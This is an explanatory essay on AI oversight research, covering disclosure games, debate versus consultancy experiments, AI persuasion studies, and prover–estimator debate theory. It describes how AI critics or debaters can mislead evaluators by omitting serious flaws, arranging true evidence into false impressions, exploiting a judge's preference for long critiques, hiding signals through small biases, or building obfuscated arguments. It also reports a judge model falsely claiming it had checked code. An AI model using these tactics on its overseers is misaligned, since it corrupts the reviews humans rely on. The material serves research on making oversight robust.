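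In the main game, senders omitted a larger share of the attributes when there were more of them. The five models omitted 8% to 52% with 12 attributes and 50% to 77% with 24, weighting each attribute by its importance to the sender's payoff. Some of these omissions were probably meant to avoid the penalty on each claim, so the figures don't measure how much the models were trying to conceal.

Omission wasn't always a good strategy. Gemini 3 Flash omitted the most in the larger game and tied for the most in the smaller one, which made receivers more suspicious and hurt its results as a sender. Unusually, GPT-4.1 mini never fabricated or exaggerated, but it left out more than half of what mattered to its payoff.

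Receivers usually didn't treat missing information as bad news. Mahmud and colleagues measured how far below average each receiver guessed the omitted attributes were. If receivers had assumed the worst, as in the example with the machines, their guesses would have been far below average. With 24 attributes, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini guessed that the omitted ones were about average or slightly above. Assuming the worst would have been a mistake, because a sender could have omitted a good attribute to save the cost of a claim. But senders who chose what to reveal had more reason to leave out bad attributes than good ones, so average guesses were probably too generous.

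Advice from earlier games gave receivers only limited help. Mahmud and colleagues told Grok in its prompt how often the most successful receivers had checked each kind of claim. Grok's average payoff rose by 3.6%, mainly because it spent less on checks rather than because it judged the sender's claims better.

The experiment shows that, when a prompt gives current kinds of language models a stake in the receiver's beliefs, they can adjust what they leave out to what the receiver can check. It doesn't show that a critic would start to omit flaws without a reason to, because the researchers gave the senders their objective and told them that omission was allowed. The senders could also prove good news, which a critic usually can't.

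## Do more persuasive AI systems inform their judges or mislead them?

In most disclosure games, the sender only has to choose what to show. A critic also has to be convincing, because evaluators can dismiss a comment they find weak. Greater persuasiveness could help evaluators accept real flaws, but it could also make them more satisfied with a critique that leaves out the worst one. Researchers have studied a similar question by having AI systems argue for an answer before a judge, their term for the evaluator. These experiments include consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer unopposed, and debate, in which two AIs argue against each other.

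### Judges who had not read the story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared the two protocols using models that are now old, such as GPT-4-Turbo. The questions were about science-fiction stories, and each came with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. The AIs could read the story but the judges couldn't. This gap represented a future in which AI systems know much more than the people supervising them.

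The AIs could quote from the story, and a tool marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. Each session had three rounds. Because model judges tend to favour longer arguments, the researchers capped the transcript at 900 words, or 300 words per round for a consultant and 150 for each debater. Consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge didn't know when.

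| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Judges who guessed would score 50%. Khan and colleagues expected people who had read the story to score at least 89%, so debate may have brought human judges close to that level. The judges could also tell fairly well when they were right. Debate verdicts given with at least 75% confidence covered 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct.

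### Selecting arguments that convince the judge

Khan and colleagues then made the AIs more persuasive without retraining them. In the most effective method, a model wrote several versions of each argument, often 16, and another model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. The researchers measured persuasiveness by how often the judge chose the side an AI argued for. This measure doesn't require knowing the right answer, so developers could use it on questions that nobody can answer.

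More persuasive AIs made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. In a tournament between 20 versions of the debaters, they were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive versions. When two equally skilled debaters face each other, extra skill therefore gives more help to the one arguing for the right answer.

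A consultant has no opponent, so greater skill makes it more convincing whether its answer is right or wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a consultant convinces the judge 80% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 40% of the time when arguing for the wrong one. The judge is then correct 80% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, or 70% overall if the two cases are equally common. If selection raises the consultant's success rates to 85% and 55%, the judge's overall accuracy falls to 65%. If the consultant always convinced the judge, accuracy would fall to 50%. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at arguing for right answers, which left more room for improvement on wrong ones.

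Asking the same model judge several times and taking the majority verdict raised accuracy by 4 percentage points in debate but lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. This would make sense if the judge's mistakes in debate are partly random, while its mistakes in consultancy come from what the consultant chose to show. Majority voting can reduce random mistakes, but it can't add evidence missing from the transcript.

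The models may also have been worse at misleading people than a dishonest model would be. They often conceded when they had to argue for a wrong answer, so the researchers adjusted the prompts and chose plausible wrong answers to reduce this. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

### What verified quotations leave open

A consultant that can't forge a quotation can still choose which passages to quote and how to describe them. Khan and colleagues had AIs present only quotations, only arguments, or both to a GPT-4-Turbo judge. The judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because an AI defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was most accurate with quotations alone, in both consultancy and debate.

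Choosing among true passages misled the judge less than choosing passages and adding a commentary. Passages that support a wrong answer by themselves may be hard to find in a short story, but a commentary can supply a connection that the text doesn't make. Critics like CriticGPT also add comments to the code they quote. An evaluator can easily check that the quoted code exists, but the comment still influences how serious the flaw seems.

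The choice of quotations remained a problem for human judges when consultants could also comment. Khan and colleagues read the transcript of every case that a human judge got wrong. In consultancy, judges most often erred because they failed to get a consultant arguing for the wrong answer to reveal the key quotations. In debate, the most common cause was a weak argument from the debater with the right answer, usually because that debater had chosen quotations badly.

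Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had found much the same when skilled people did the arguing. Their participants, mostly members of a university debating team, argued about similar stories using quotations that the software verified as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When a consultant defended the wrong answer, the judge believed it 40% of the time.

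Consultants revealed more of the story to judges than debaters did, an average of 5.8% compared with 3.5% for the two debaters together, and their sessions were longer. But in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. The amount of genuine evidence evidently mattered less than who chose it and whether anyone could add what was missing. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy partway through the study and the participants changed over time.

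An opponent doesn't always supply the missing evidence. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story. The debaters were people who had the text and wanted to win, so these omissions were mistakes. Michael and colleagues expect more skilled debaters to make fewer of them.

When GPT-4 argued instead, debate had no advantage, with 78% accuracy compared with 80% for consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. When it was the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended a wrong answer and only 74% of the time if it defended the right one, perhaps because its lies were unconvincing and easy to recognise. Michael and colleagues concluded that consultancy gets worse as the consultant becomes more skilled, and the later experiments with GPT-4-Turbo fit that prediction.

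### How persuasive current models are

Models have become much better at persuasion since then. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than human experts, who included world championship debaters. This was true even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000. In the last experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional canvassers did.

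The AI's advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. The study was about persuading people in conversation, which isn't the same as misleading them. But if people are persuaded by the amount of information, a critic that makes many true comments about minor flaws could convince them that it has reviewed the program thoroughly.

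*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) studied how much persuasion depends on false statements. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. They rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. An automated fact-check classified about 90% of the theories as false.

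| Instructions to GPT-4o | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against it | Claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Persuade using only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate removed about two-thirds of its persuasive effect when it argued for a conspiracy theory, but made no significant difference when it argued against one. False claims therefore seem to account for much of the original effect of arguing for conspiracy theories. A fact-check by another language model still rated about one claim in 17 false under the instruction, so the remaining effect isn't purely due to true statements. The instruction may also have made GPT-4o more cautious in other ways.

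These results are moderately reassuring about critics that can't lie, but a critic whose goal is to get an answer accepted has an easier task than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o had to persuade people of something they doubted. The critic may only need to avoid spoiling the good impression an answer has already made, and it can do that by leaving out a comment, without making any argument.

Participants also didn't notice much bias. In an earlier experiment in the same study, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, they rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories about as unbiased as the one that argued against them. They found the conspiracy-promoting AI's arguments stronger and said it gave them more new information. An evaluator's impression that a critic is informative and fair is therefore weak evidence that it is.

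People may resist false claims better when they can discuss them. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), true claims were more persuasive than false ones only in conversation, and only for people who were already confident in their view. Bare hints were as likely to move people from a true answer to a false one as the reverse. A written critique falls between a hint and a conversation, because it gives reasons but the evaluator often can't question them. Evaluators who start out unsure, as people judging work beyond their expertise usually will, may have little protection against false claims.

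### True statements that add up to a false impression

Hu, He and colleagues (2026) ran a purer test of misleading with the truth, using AI systems as the readers. Their paper, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, started from 1,090 rumours about six news events, including the 2014 siege of a café in Sydney. For each rumour, one model drafted a narrative from truthful material, a second arranged it into a series of posts, and a third checked the posts against the sources and returned them for revision. The posts were meant to suggest the rumour without stating it as fact. Another model then read them and judged whether they supported the rumour.

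In the Sydney example, the posts reported that police had surrounded the café, that hostages were visible through the windows and that someone had counted 13 people. The reader concluded that there were 13 hostages, although the posts didn't establish that all 13 people were hostages. Of the 14 models tested as readers, 12 accepted more than 65% of the rumours. Hu and colleagues counted each acceptance as an error because the posts didn't establish the rumour, whether or not it was true.

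Selecting and arranging the posts greatly increased acceptance. For rumours about the *Charlie Hebdo* attack, acceptance was 77% with the full procedure and 27% when a single model wrote the posts from one prompt. Omitting the step that arranged the posts, or the one that revised them, also reduced acceptance. Acceptance stayed above 50% even when five readers' verdicts were combined by majority vote, or when another model reviewed their reports along with the posts.

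Hu and colleagues didn't test people, and persuading a model that posts support a rumour is different from persuading an evaluator that a program is safe. The experiment is more directly relevant when a model judges the critiques, as often happens in training. The researchers also built a monitor that checks whether any individual post directly supports the claim, and showing its assessment to the readers improved their decisions by 5.6 to 29 percentage points. Human evaluators could usefully make a similar check by asking whether any comment in a critique shows that the program has no serious flaw, and they will always find that none does.

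### Is a lone critic a consultant or a debater?

A critic that reviews an answer without an opponent resembles a consultant in that one AI chooses what to show, nobody replies, and the evaluator has to work out what is missing. The evaluator may be in a worse position than the judges in Khan and colleagues' study, who could question the consultant, because many critics deliver a single written critique and the evaluator asks nothing. When the judge in that study was a model, more rounds of questions improved accuracy because consultants defending wrong answers became less persuasive.

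These accuracy figures may not apply directly to critics, because the researchers assigned consultants the wrong answer half the time, while a critic chooses its own points and may nearly always be honest. In the experiment with human consultants, judges were right 74% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the consultant was dishonest. If both kinds of session were equally common, judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. If consultants were honest nine times out of ten and judges behaved the same way, accuracy would be about 85%. But judges who knew that consultants were usually honest would probably trust them more, and then be right less than 60% of the time when they were dishonest.

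Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to be a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a model learns to convince people of claims whether or not they are true. Consultancy isn't an estimate of how often such a model misleads people.

The judges also couldn't read the story, whereas an evaluator can usually see the answer under review and sometimes test it. A critic is also supposed to argue against the answer. If it really looks for flaws, the generator's answer and the critique form a short debate. If it tries to get the answer accepted, the evaluator in effect faces two consultants supporting the same verdict, one of whom appears to be an opponent.

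### When one critique is enough

The experiment closest to ordinary AI review is in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). One copy of a model wrote and defended an answer, and another copy, the critic, chose whether to agree with it. A weaker model saw the problem and the answer and judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared this with a version of consultancy in which the first copy defended its answer with no critic. No model had to argue for a position it believed to be false, so the consultants didn't have the artificial disadvantage they had in earlier experiments.

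The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers the researchers could check automatically. They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores for identifying correct answers and for identifying incorrect ones. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was right, according to a review of transcripts.

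| Model that answers and criticises | Judge | Task | Gain from adding the critic (points) | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
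| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. In the first pairing, the gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, because these improved its performance without the critic. In the three pairings where the critic helped, judges accepted incorrect answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected correct ones about as often as they did without it.

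Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later exchanges, the judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. A single critique did almost as well as a full debate, which is encouraging because people already use critics to write single critiques.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that held in the three successful pairings but not in the other two. The critic was better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than the judge was from the answer alone, and the judge treated the critic's comments as claims to check. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was not meaningfully better than the judge, and the judges did less checking of their own once they had a critique to read. Because the two conditions held or failed together, the experiment can't show how much each one matters.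 The researchers also warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a case in which the critic helped. A programming problem asked for a tree with *n* points in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the program only ruled out totals below *n*, so it would treat a request for 3 points and a total of 3 as possible, although the minimum is 5. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and a trivial case, found nothing wrong and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the true minimum and gave an input on which the program would fail, the judge worked out the minimum for itself, traced the input and rejected the program.

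In another case, a critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong output when *n* was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table that looked like a check and falsely claimed in it that the program handled this case separately. It confidently rejected the objection. An evaluator can therefore miss a serious flaw even when the critic reports it.

In the successful pairings, once the judges could see the critic's opening message, their scores came within 3 points of the critic's own. They had gained the critic's ability to recognise bad answers, but not much more. The critics mostly erred by endorsing incorrect answers rather than inventing objections, particularly on the logic puzzles. If the critic in the first example had left out the comment about the minimum total, the judge would probably have accepted the program, as it did without a critic.

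### Training a critic to win

The experiments described so far obtained persuasive arguments through selection or prompting, but developers would probably train models to produce them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdict of a weaker judge model as the reward. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the solutions got worse, because the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers. The researchers then also trained the same model as a critic, rewarding it in that role when the judge rejected the solution.

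With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for answers that were actually correct. Its accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more than the 2-point gain because developers who can't measure accuracy wouldn't know when to stop training.

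The critic could also learn to mislead the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques became much longer, and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length, persuading the judge to reject correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to this unless developers restrict the players. They report that in a similar study by Wells and colleagues, the critic also learned to win with spurious objections.

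A limit of up to 150 words solved the problem in these experiments, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it can prevent the critic from saying enough. The limit would matter more if evaluators had to rate a program by all of its flaws, because in these experiments one convincing error was enough to reject a solution.

All of these studies measure whether the judge reaches the right verdict, but an AI still has some choice in how it argues for that verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater that has to show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater can win honestly while choosing the evidence that points to neglected maintenance, and so influence what the judge believes about a question nobody asked. In the paper's mathematical model, a debater slants each of its reports by an amount too small for its opponent to challenge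 successfully. Over many rounds, these small distortions can convey substantial information with little effect on the debater's chance of winning.

Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge a consistent bias across many rounds, even if no single report is inaccurate enough to count as an error. This would make the bias harder to hide, but the judge would have more to check. Their result is theoretical and concerns information that a debater adds, but a critic has the same kind of freedom over what it leaves out. For example, the proof grader can earn full reward for reporting only one of two fatal errors.

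## Would an opposing critic bring the hidden flaws out?

A second critic that gains by exposing flaws might guard against one that hides them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises debate experiments that give this idea some support. Judges generally did better with two opposing AIs than with a single AI that argued for the wrong answer half the time. But in many of those experiments, the evidence judges lacked was a passage in a short story, which a competent opponent could find. A second critic may help much less when the flaw is very hard to find, or when that critic has its own reason not to reveal it.

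### Rivals with opposite interests

When only one party supplies the evidence, the evaluator has to be sceptical about what is missing. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that competition between parties who can't forge evidence generally isn't enough to bring out everything relevant if the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for scepticism and prior knowledge. The economists Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition for full disclosure as a requirement that some party wants the truth known, whatever it is.

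In the example of the program with five flaws, the first critic reports only the four minor ones, and the program passes with a rating of 5. A second critic that wants the program rejected has a strong incentive to report the serious flaw, which lowers the rating to 1. The evaluator doesn't have to work out what the first critic was trying to do.

An opposing critic also makes silence easier to interpret. In the earlier calculation, 30% of answers were flawed and a critic caught 90% of the flawed ones. When the critic reported nothing, the risk that the answer was flawed was 4%, and a 20% chance that the critic was hiding flaws raised it to 11%. If a second critic, equally capable and certain to want the answer rejected, also reports nothing, the risk is at most about 4%, however dishonest the first critic is. This assumes that the evaluator can dismiss any false alarms.

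However, two critics with opposite interests in the verdict don't necessarily have opposite interests in revealing each flaw. If one fatal flaw is enough for rejection, the second critic gains nothing by reporting another, like the proof grader described earlier.

### Following one disputed claim

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through a contest of this kind. Two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever helps one agent win hurts the other. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

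"AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One agent suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent doesn't think it can change the judge's mind again. Neither agent lists everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the weather. An agent that abandons its answer for a better one, such as Hawaii, loses.

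A debate is therefore designed to produce a correct verdict, not a complete list of flaws. A critic trained this way could point out only a small fraction of the flaws and still fully achieve that goal.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same process could work in code review. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The AI that wrote the code defends it by tracing the function step by step. The critic disputes one step, which calls a software library, and the other AI cites the library's documentation. The critic answers that the company runs a different version of the library. The human judge only has to check which version is installed.

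This narrowing lets a weak judge settle a very large question. Suppose one AI, the defender, states how many prime numbers there are below 1,048,576 (2 to the power of 20) and how many are in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent, the challenger, says which. The defender then splits that half in two and states the count for each part. After 20 splits only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

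Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. If both debaters play perfectly and have enough rounds, a judge who can only do quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them takes an astronomical amount of time. Without a debate, the same judge could only confirm answers that come with a short, checkable proof.

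"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment in which two AI agents took turns revealing pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit. The agents could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't alter them. With six pixels, the debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The judge was a simple image classifier, so the result is little evidence about how people would judge, but it shows that competition can make selected evidence informative.

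The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the primes example, the challenger has to know which half contains the wrong count. A challenger that knows only that the total is wrong can't tell which half to choose, so the judge may end up checking a number that the defender reported truthfully.

### Errors that nobody can locate

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that this problem came up in tests of debate with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step was at fault. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments.

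For example, it is much easier to show that a large number isn't prime than to find its factors. If a number *n* is prime and greater than 2, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by *n* always leaves a remainder of 1. For 91, the remainder is 64, so 91 can't be prime, but the test doesn't reveal that its factors are 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, a more reliable version, works quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits. But no known method can feasibly factor such a number if it is the product of two large, randomly chosen primes, and common encryption methods rely on this.

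Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show how a debate can fail. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that such a number is prime. It divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. The honest debater can run the Miller–Rabin test and be confident that at least one of these claims is false, but it can't say which without finding out roughly where a factor is. If it guesses, the dishonest debater divides the chosen range into smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. After repeated guesses, they will almost certainly end on a number that isn't a factor, and the dishonest debater will win.

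Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain that finding a factor is much harder than finding a mistake in the proof of a primality test. They worried more about ordinary arguments. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, including one about icebergs.

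Their recipe is to choose a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim must also support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. After doing this many times, a debater with a wrong answer has probably made several useful false assumptions, without needing to know which ones are false.

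Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano give two examples that each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. At the end of a branch, the honest debater might be nearly 100% sure of a claim and the dishonest one 96% sure. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

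Checking a few steps doesn't help much. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that exactly one is false. The judge checks ten steps at random and finds nothing wrong. This would happen 90% of the time if the argument were flawed and every time if it were sound, so the chance that it is flawed falls only to about 47%.

An honest critic can be in the same position as the honest debater. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a code change that puts all of a task's logic into one enormous function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that the function contains bugs without being able to point to one, and the programmer may not know where they are either. An honest critic can then say only that it suspects a flaw somewhere.

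A dishonest critic that has found a serious flaw can say nothing and later claim that the flaw was too hard to locate, and the evaluator will struggle to prove otherwise. Evaluators could ask critics to report suspicions too, but a critic that wants the program rejected could then report a suspicion about any complicated program, including a sound one. Rewarding only specific, confirmed flaws would discourage this, but it would also teach honest critics to leave out their suspicions.

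### Giving each claim a probability

Prover–estimator debate is an attempt to make vague suspicions useful. The prover defends an answer, like the generator in a code review. The estimator takes the critic's place, but it doesn't have to say which claim is false. It only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. In outline, the debate works like this:

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the main claim is true.
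2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every possible combination of true and false sub-claims. This implies a probability for each sub-claim, and a new probability for the claim that they support.
4. The prover chooses one sub-claim, and the debate continues from step 2 with that sub-claim as the current claim.
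5. In the last round, a person judges the current claim directly.

In each round, the prover's expected reward is

weight × direction × (new probability − earlier probability).

The direction is +1 if the prover said the earlier probability was too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. In the last round, the person's judgement replaces the new probability. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. For example, if the estimator first gives a claim 30% and its later estimates imply 80%, a prover that said "too low" gains half of the round's weight. The weights increase each round, so an estimator that lies early and corrects itself later loses more than it gained.

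Now suppose that the prover falsely claims that a huge number is prime, and splits the possible factors into four ranges. Each sub-claim is that one of these ranges contains no factor. Suppose also that exactly one range contains a factor and neither AI has any idea which. The estimator gives the main claim a 0% chance of being true. It gives each sub-claim 75%, because one of the four is false and each is equally likely to be the false one.

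The prover picks a sub-claim and says that 75% is too low. To simplify further, suppose a person can judge this sub-claim immediately, with a weight of 1. The prover gains 0.25 if the sub-claim is true (a 75% chance) and loses 0.75 if it is false (a 25% chance), so its average gain is 0.1875 − 0.1875 = 0. Saying that 75% is too high also gains nothing on average. If the prover knew which sub-claim was false, it could pick that one, say "too high" and gain 0.75, but it would be exposing its own error.

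Roughly, the prover can't tell the estimator's probabilities from the truth. About three-quarters of the claims that the estimator gives 75% are true, and the prover can't pick out the false ones. More precisely, any test that the prover could feasibly run would give nearly the same average result on the real answers as on answers drawn at random from the estimator's probabilities. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by challenging the estimates. The remaining reward is a small one at the start of the debate for agreeing with the estimator's first probability, and on average the prover earns it about as often as it is correct.

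### What the proof covers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover in this protocol can earn at least a certain reward on most questions, even against an estimator with more computing power. They also prove that for any strategy the prover might use, some estimator limits the prover's average reward to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The prover therefore does best by answering correctly. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but not exponentially more as the questions get longer.

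The extra computation grows very quickly with the number of sub-claims in each round. It includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* sub-claims, which is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs the estimator in a way that nobody could carry out on hard questions. It starts with equal probabilities and adjusts them whenever the prover could tell them from the truth, and these adjustments require the correct answers. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but developers would have to find one by ordinary training.

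The most restrictive assumption is stability, which means that the prover's argument mustn't depend too much on any one sub-claim. To see why the protocol needs this, suppose the number is prime and the prover knows that all four sub-claims are true. A dishonest estimator could still give the main claim a probability of 0% and each sub-claim 75%, which is completely wrong about the main claim but only 25 percentage points off on each sub-claim. With 100 sub-claims, it could give each one 99% and be only 1 point off, leaving the honest prover almost nothing to challenge.

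An argument has a stability parameter ρ (the Greek letter rho) if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. If the conclusion needs all 100 sub-claims to be true, ρ is 100. But suppose the claim is that most of 90 studies support a drug, and 60 of them do. 15 of those 60 would have to be wrong to bring the number down to 45, which is half, so ρ is 60/15, or 4. A low ρ makes it easier to reward an honest prover, because the prover's guaranteed reward shrinks by a factor of ρ with every round.

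If the prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects its answer even when the answer is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake. But it could be a serious limitation for critics, because a single serious flaw anywhere in a program makes the claim "this program has no serious flaw" false. The researchers suggest that the prover should supply enough tests for the case to hold up even if some are unconvincing. This would work better for behaviour that many tests cover than for a security hole in one line.

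The original 2025 version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error.

In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change people's views about how serious obfuscated arguments are. Her original question was how to tell a large honest argument from an obfuscated one, and she didn't think this protocol solved the examples she and Christiano gave. Rejecting both kinds keeps out the dishonest argument but also loses the honest one. She thought such arguments might turn out to be rare in practice, or that honest debaters could learn to use more independent evidence.

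Another commenter asked what happens if people consistently misjudge certain claims. The prover writes the sub-claims, so it might steer the debate towards those claims. Irving replied that systematic human error was a big issue for this approach and that researchers needed to do more work on it.

### Objecting to fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the estimator's probabilities with a simpler choice. The defender splits its claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The challenger can then either choose a sub-claim to debate next or show that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, in which case the defender loses.

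Suppose the defender's claim depends on whether most papers in a field support an assumption, and the defender says two-thirds do. If most don't, the defender must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those it counts as supporting. A challenger who picks one of these at random has at least a 25% chance of finding a false claim. If the defender instead says 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption, one mistake could reverse the conclusion, so the challenger objects that the argument is too fragile.

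The challenger therefore doesn't need to know where the error is. With 99 sub-claims at each of three levels, the full argument would have 970,299 claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4 at every level, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending on a false claim, so 200 independent debates would find one about 96% of the time.

This protocol covers the same kinds of problem as prover–estimator debate, but its guarantees are stronger. They apply to each question instead of on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can need substantially fewer human judgements on these problems unless it assumes something about how people arrive at their answers. Better rules for debate are therefore unlikely to help with fragile arguments unless researchers can make further assumptions about human judgement. This fits Barnes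 and Christiano's conclusion from their experiments that people may only be able to trust arguments in which random checks would find a flaw.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first reported attempt to train models with prover–estimator debate, which had little success. Small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, debated questions about long passages. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60%, and the prover hardly changed from its starting point. In a transcript from a somewhat larger model, the sub-claims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

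Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way that models learn. Their experiments can't distinguish this explanation from the weakness of the models, which were far less capable than current ones. Guan and Hou also kept the debates short and didn't include any deliberately obfuscated arguments. They showed that the protocol isn't easy to train, but they didn't test whether it would stop a capable prover from hiding an error.

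### Choosing among winning arguments

As the example of the unsafe bridge showed, a debater with several ways to win can choose the one that also serves another purpose. Holland and colleagues describe such a debater as maximising

task success + λ × hidden objective,

where λ (lambda) is the weight that it gives to something other than winning.

They use a search problem to show how much a choice between correct answers can reveal. The task is to find any marked entry in a long list. Suppose four entries are marked, three in one half of the list and one in the other. A program that searches at random will return an entry from the half with three marks 75% of the time. Its answer is always correct, but it also hints at where most of the marks are, which is information the task doesn't require. A program with a hidden objective could search one half more often and still return only correct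 answers.

A critic could do the same with a program that has fatal flaws in both its login code and its payment code. If the critic always reported only the login flaw, evaluators might think the payment code is sound. An opponent whose objective depends only on the verdict would have no reason to object, because either flaw justifies rejection.

Holland and colleagues' main theorem concerns a different kind of choice. It applies to an earlier form of debate in which one AI works through a long computation and reports a probability at each step, while the other can dispute any report that is too inaccurate. The first AI shifts every report slightly up or down to signal the answer to a hidden yes-or-no question. If each shift has size Δ and there are *T* rounds, the information conveyed grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T* until the debate has revealed a fixed share of what there was to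 learn.

A slightly biased coin works in a similar way. If it lands heads 51% of the time, you learn almost nothing about the bias from 100 tosses. In 10,000 tosses, you would expect 100 more heads than from a fair coin, which is twice the typical random variation.

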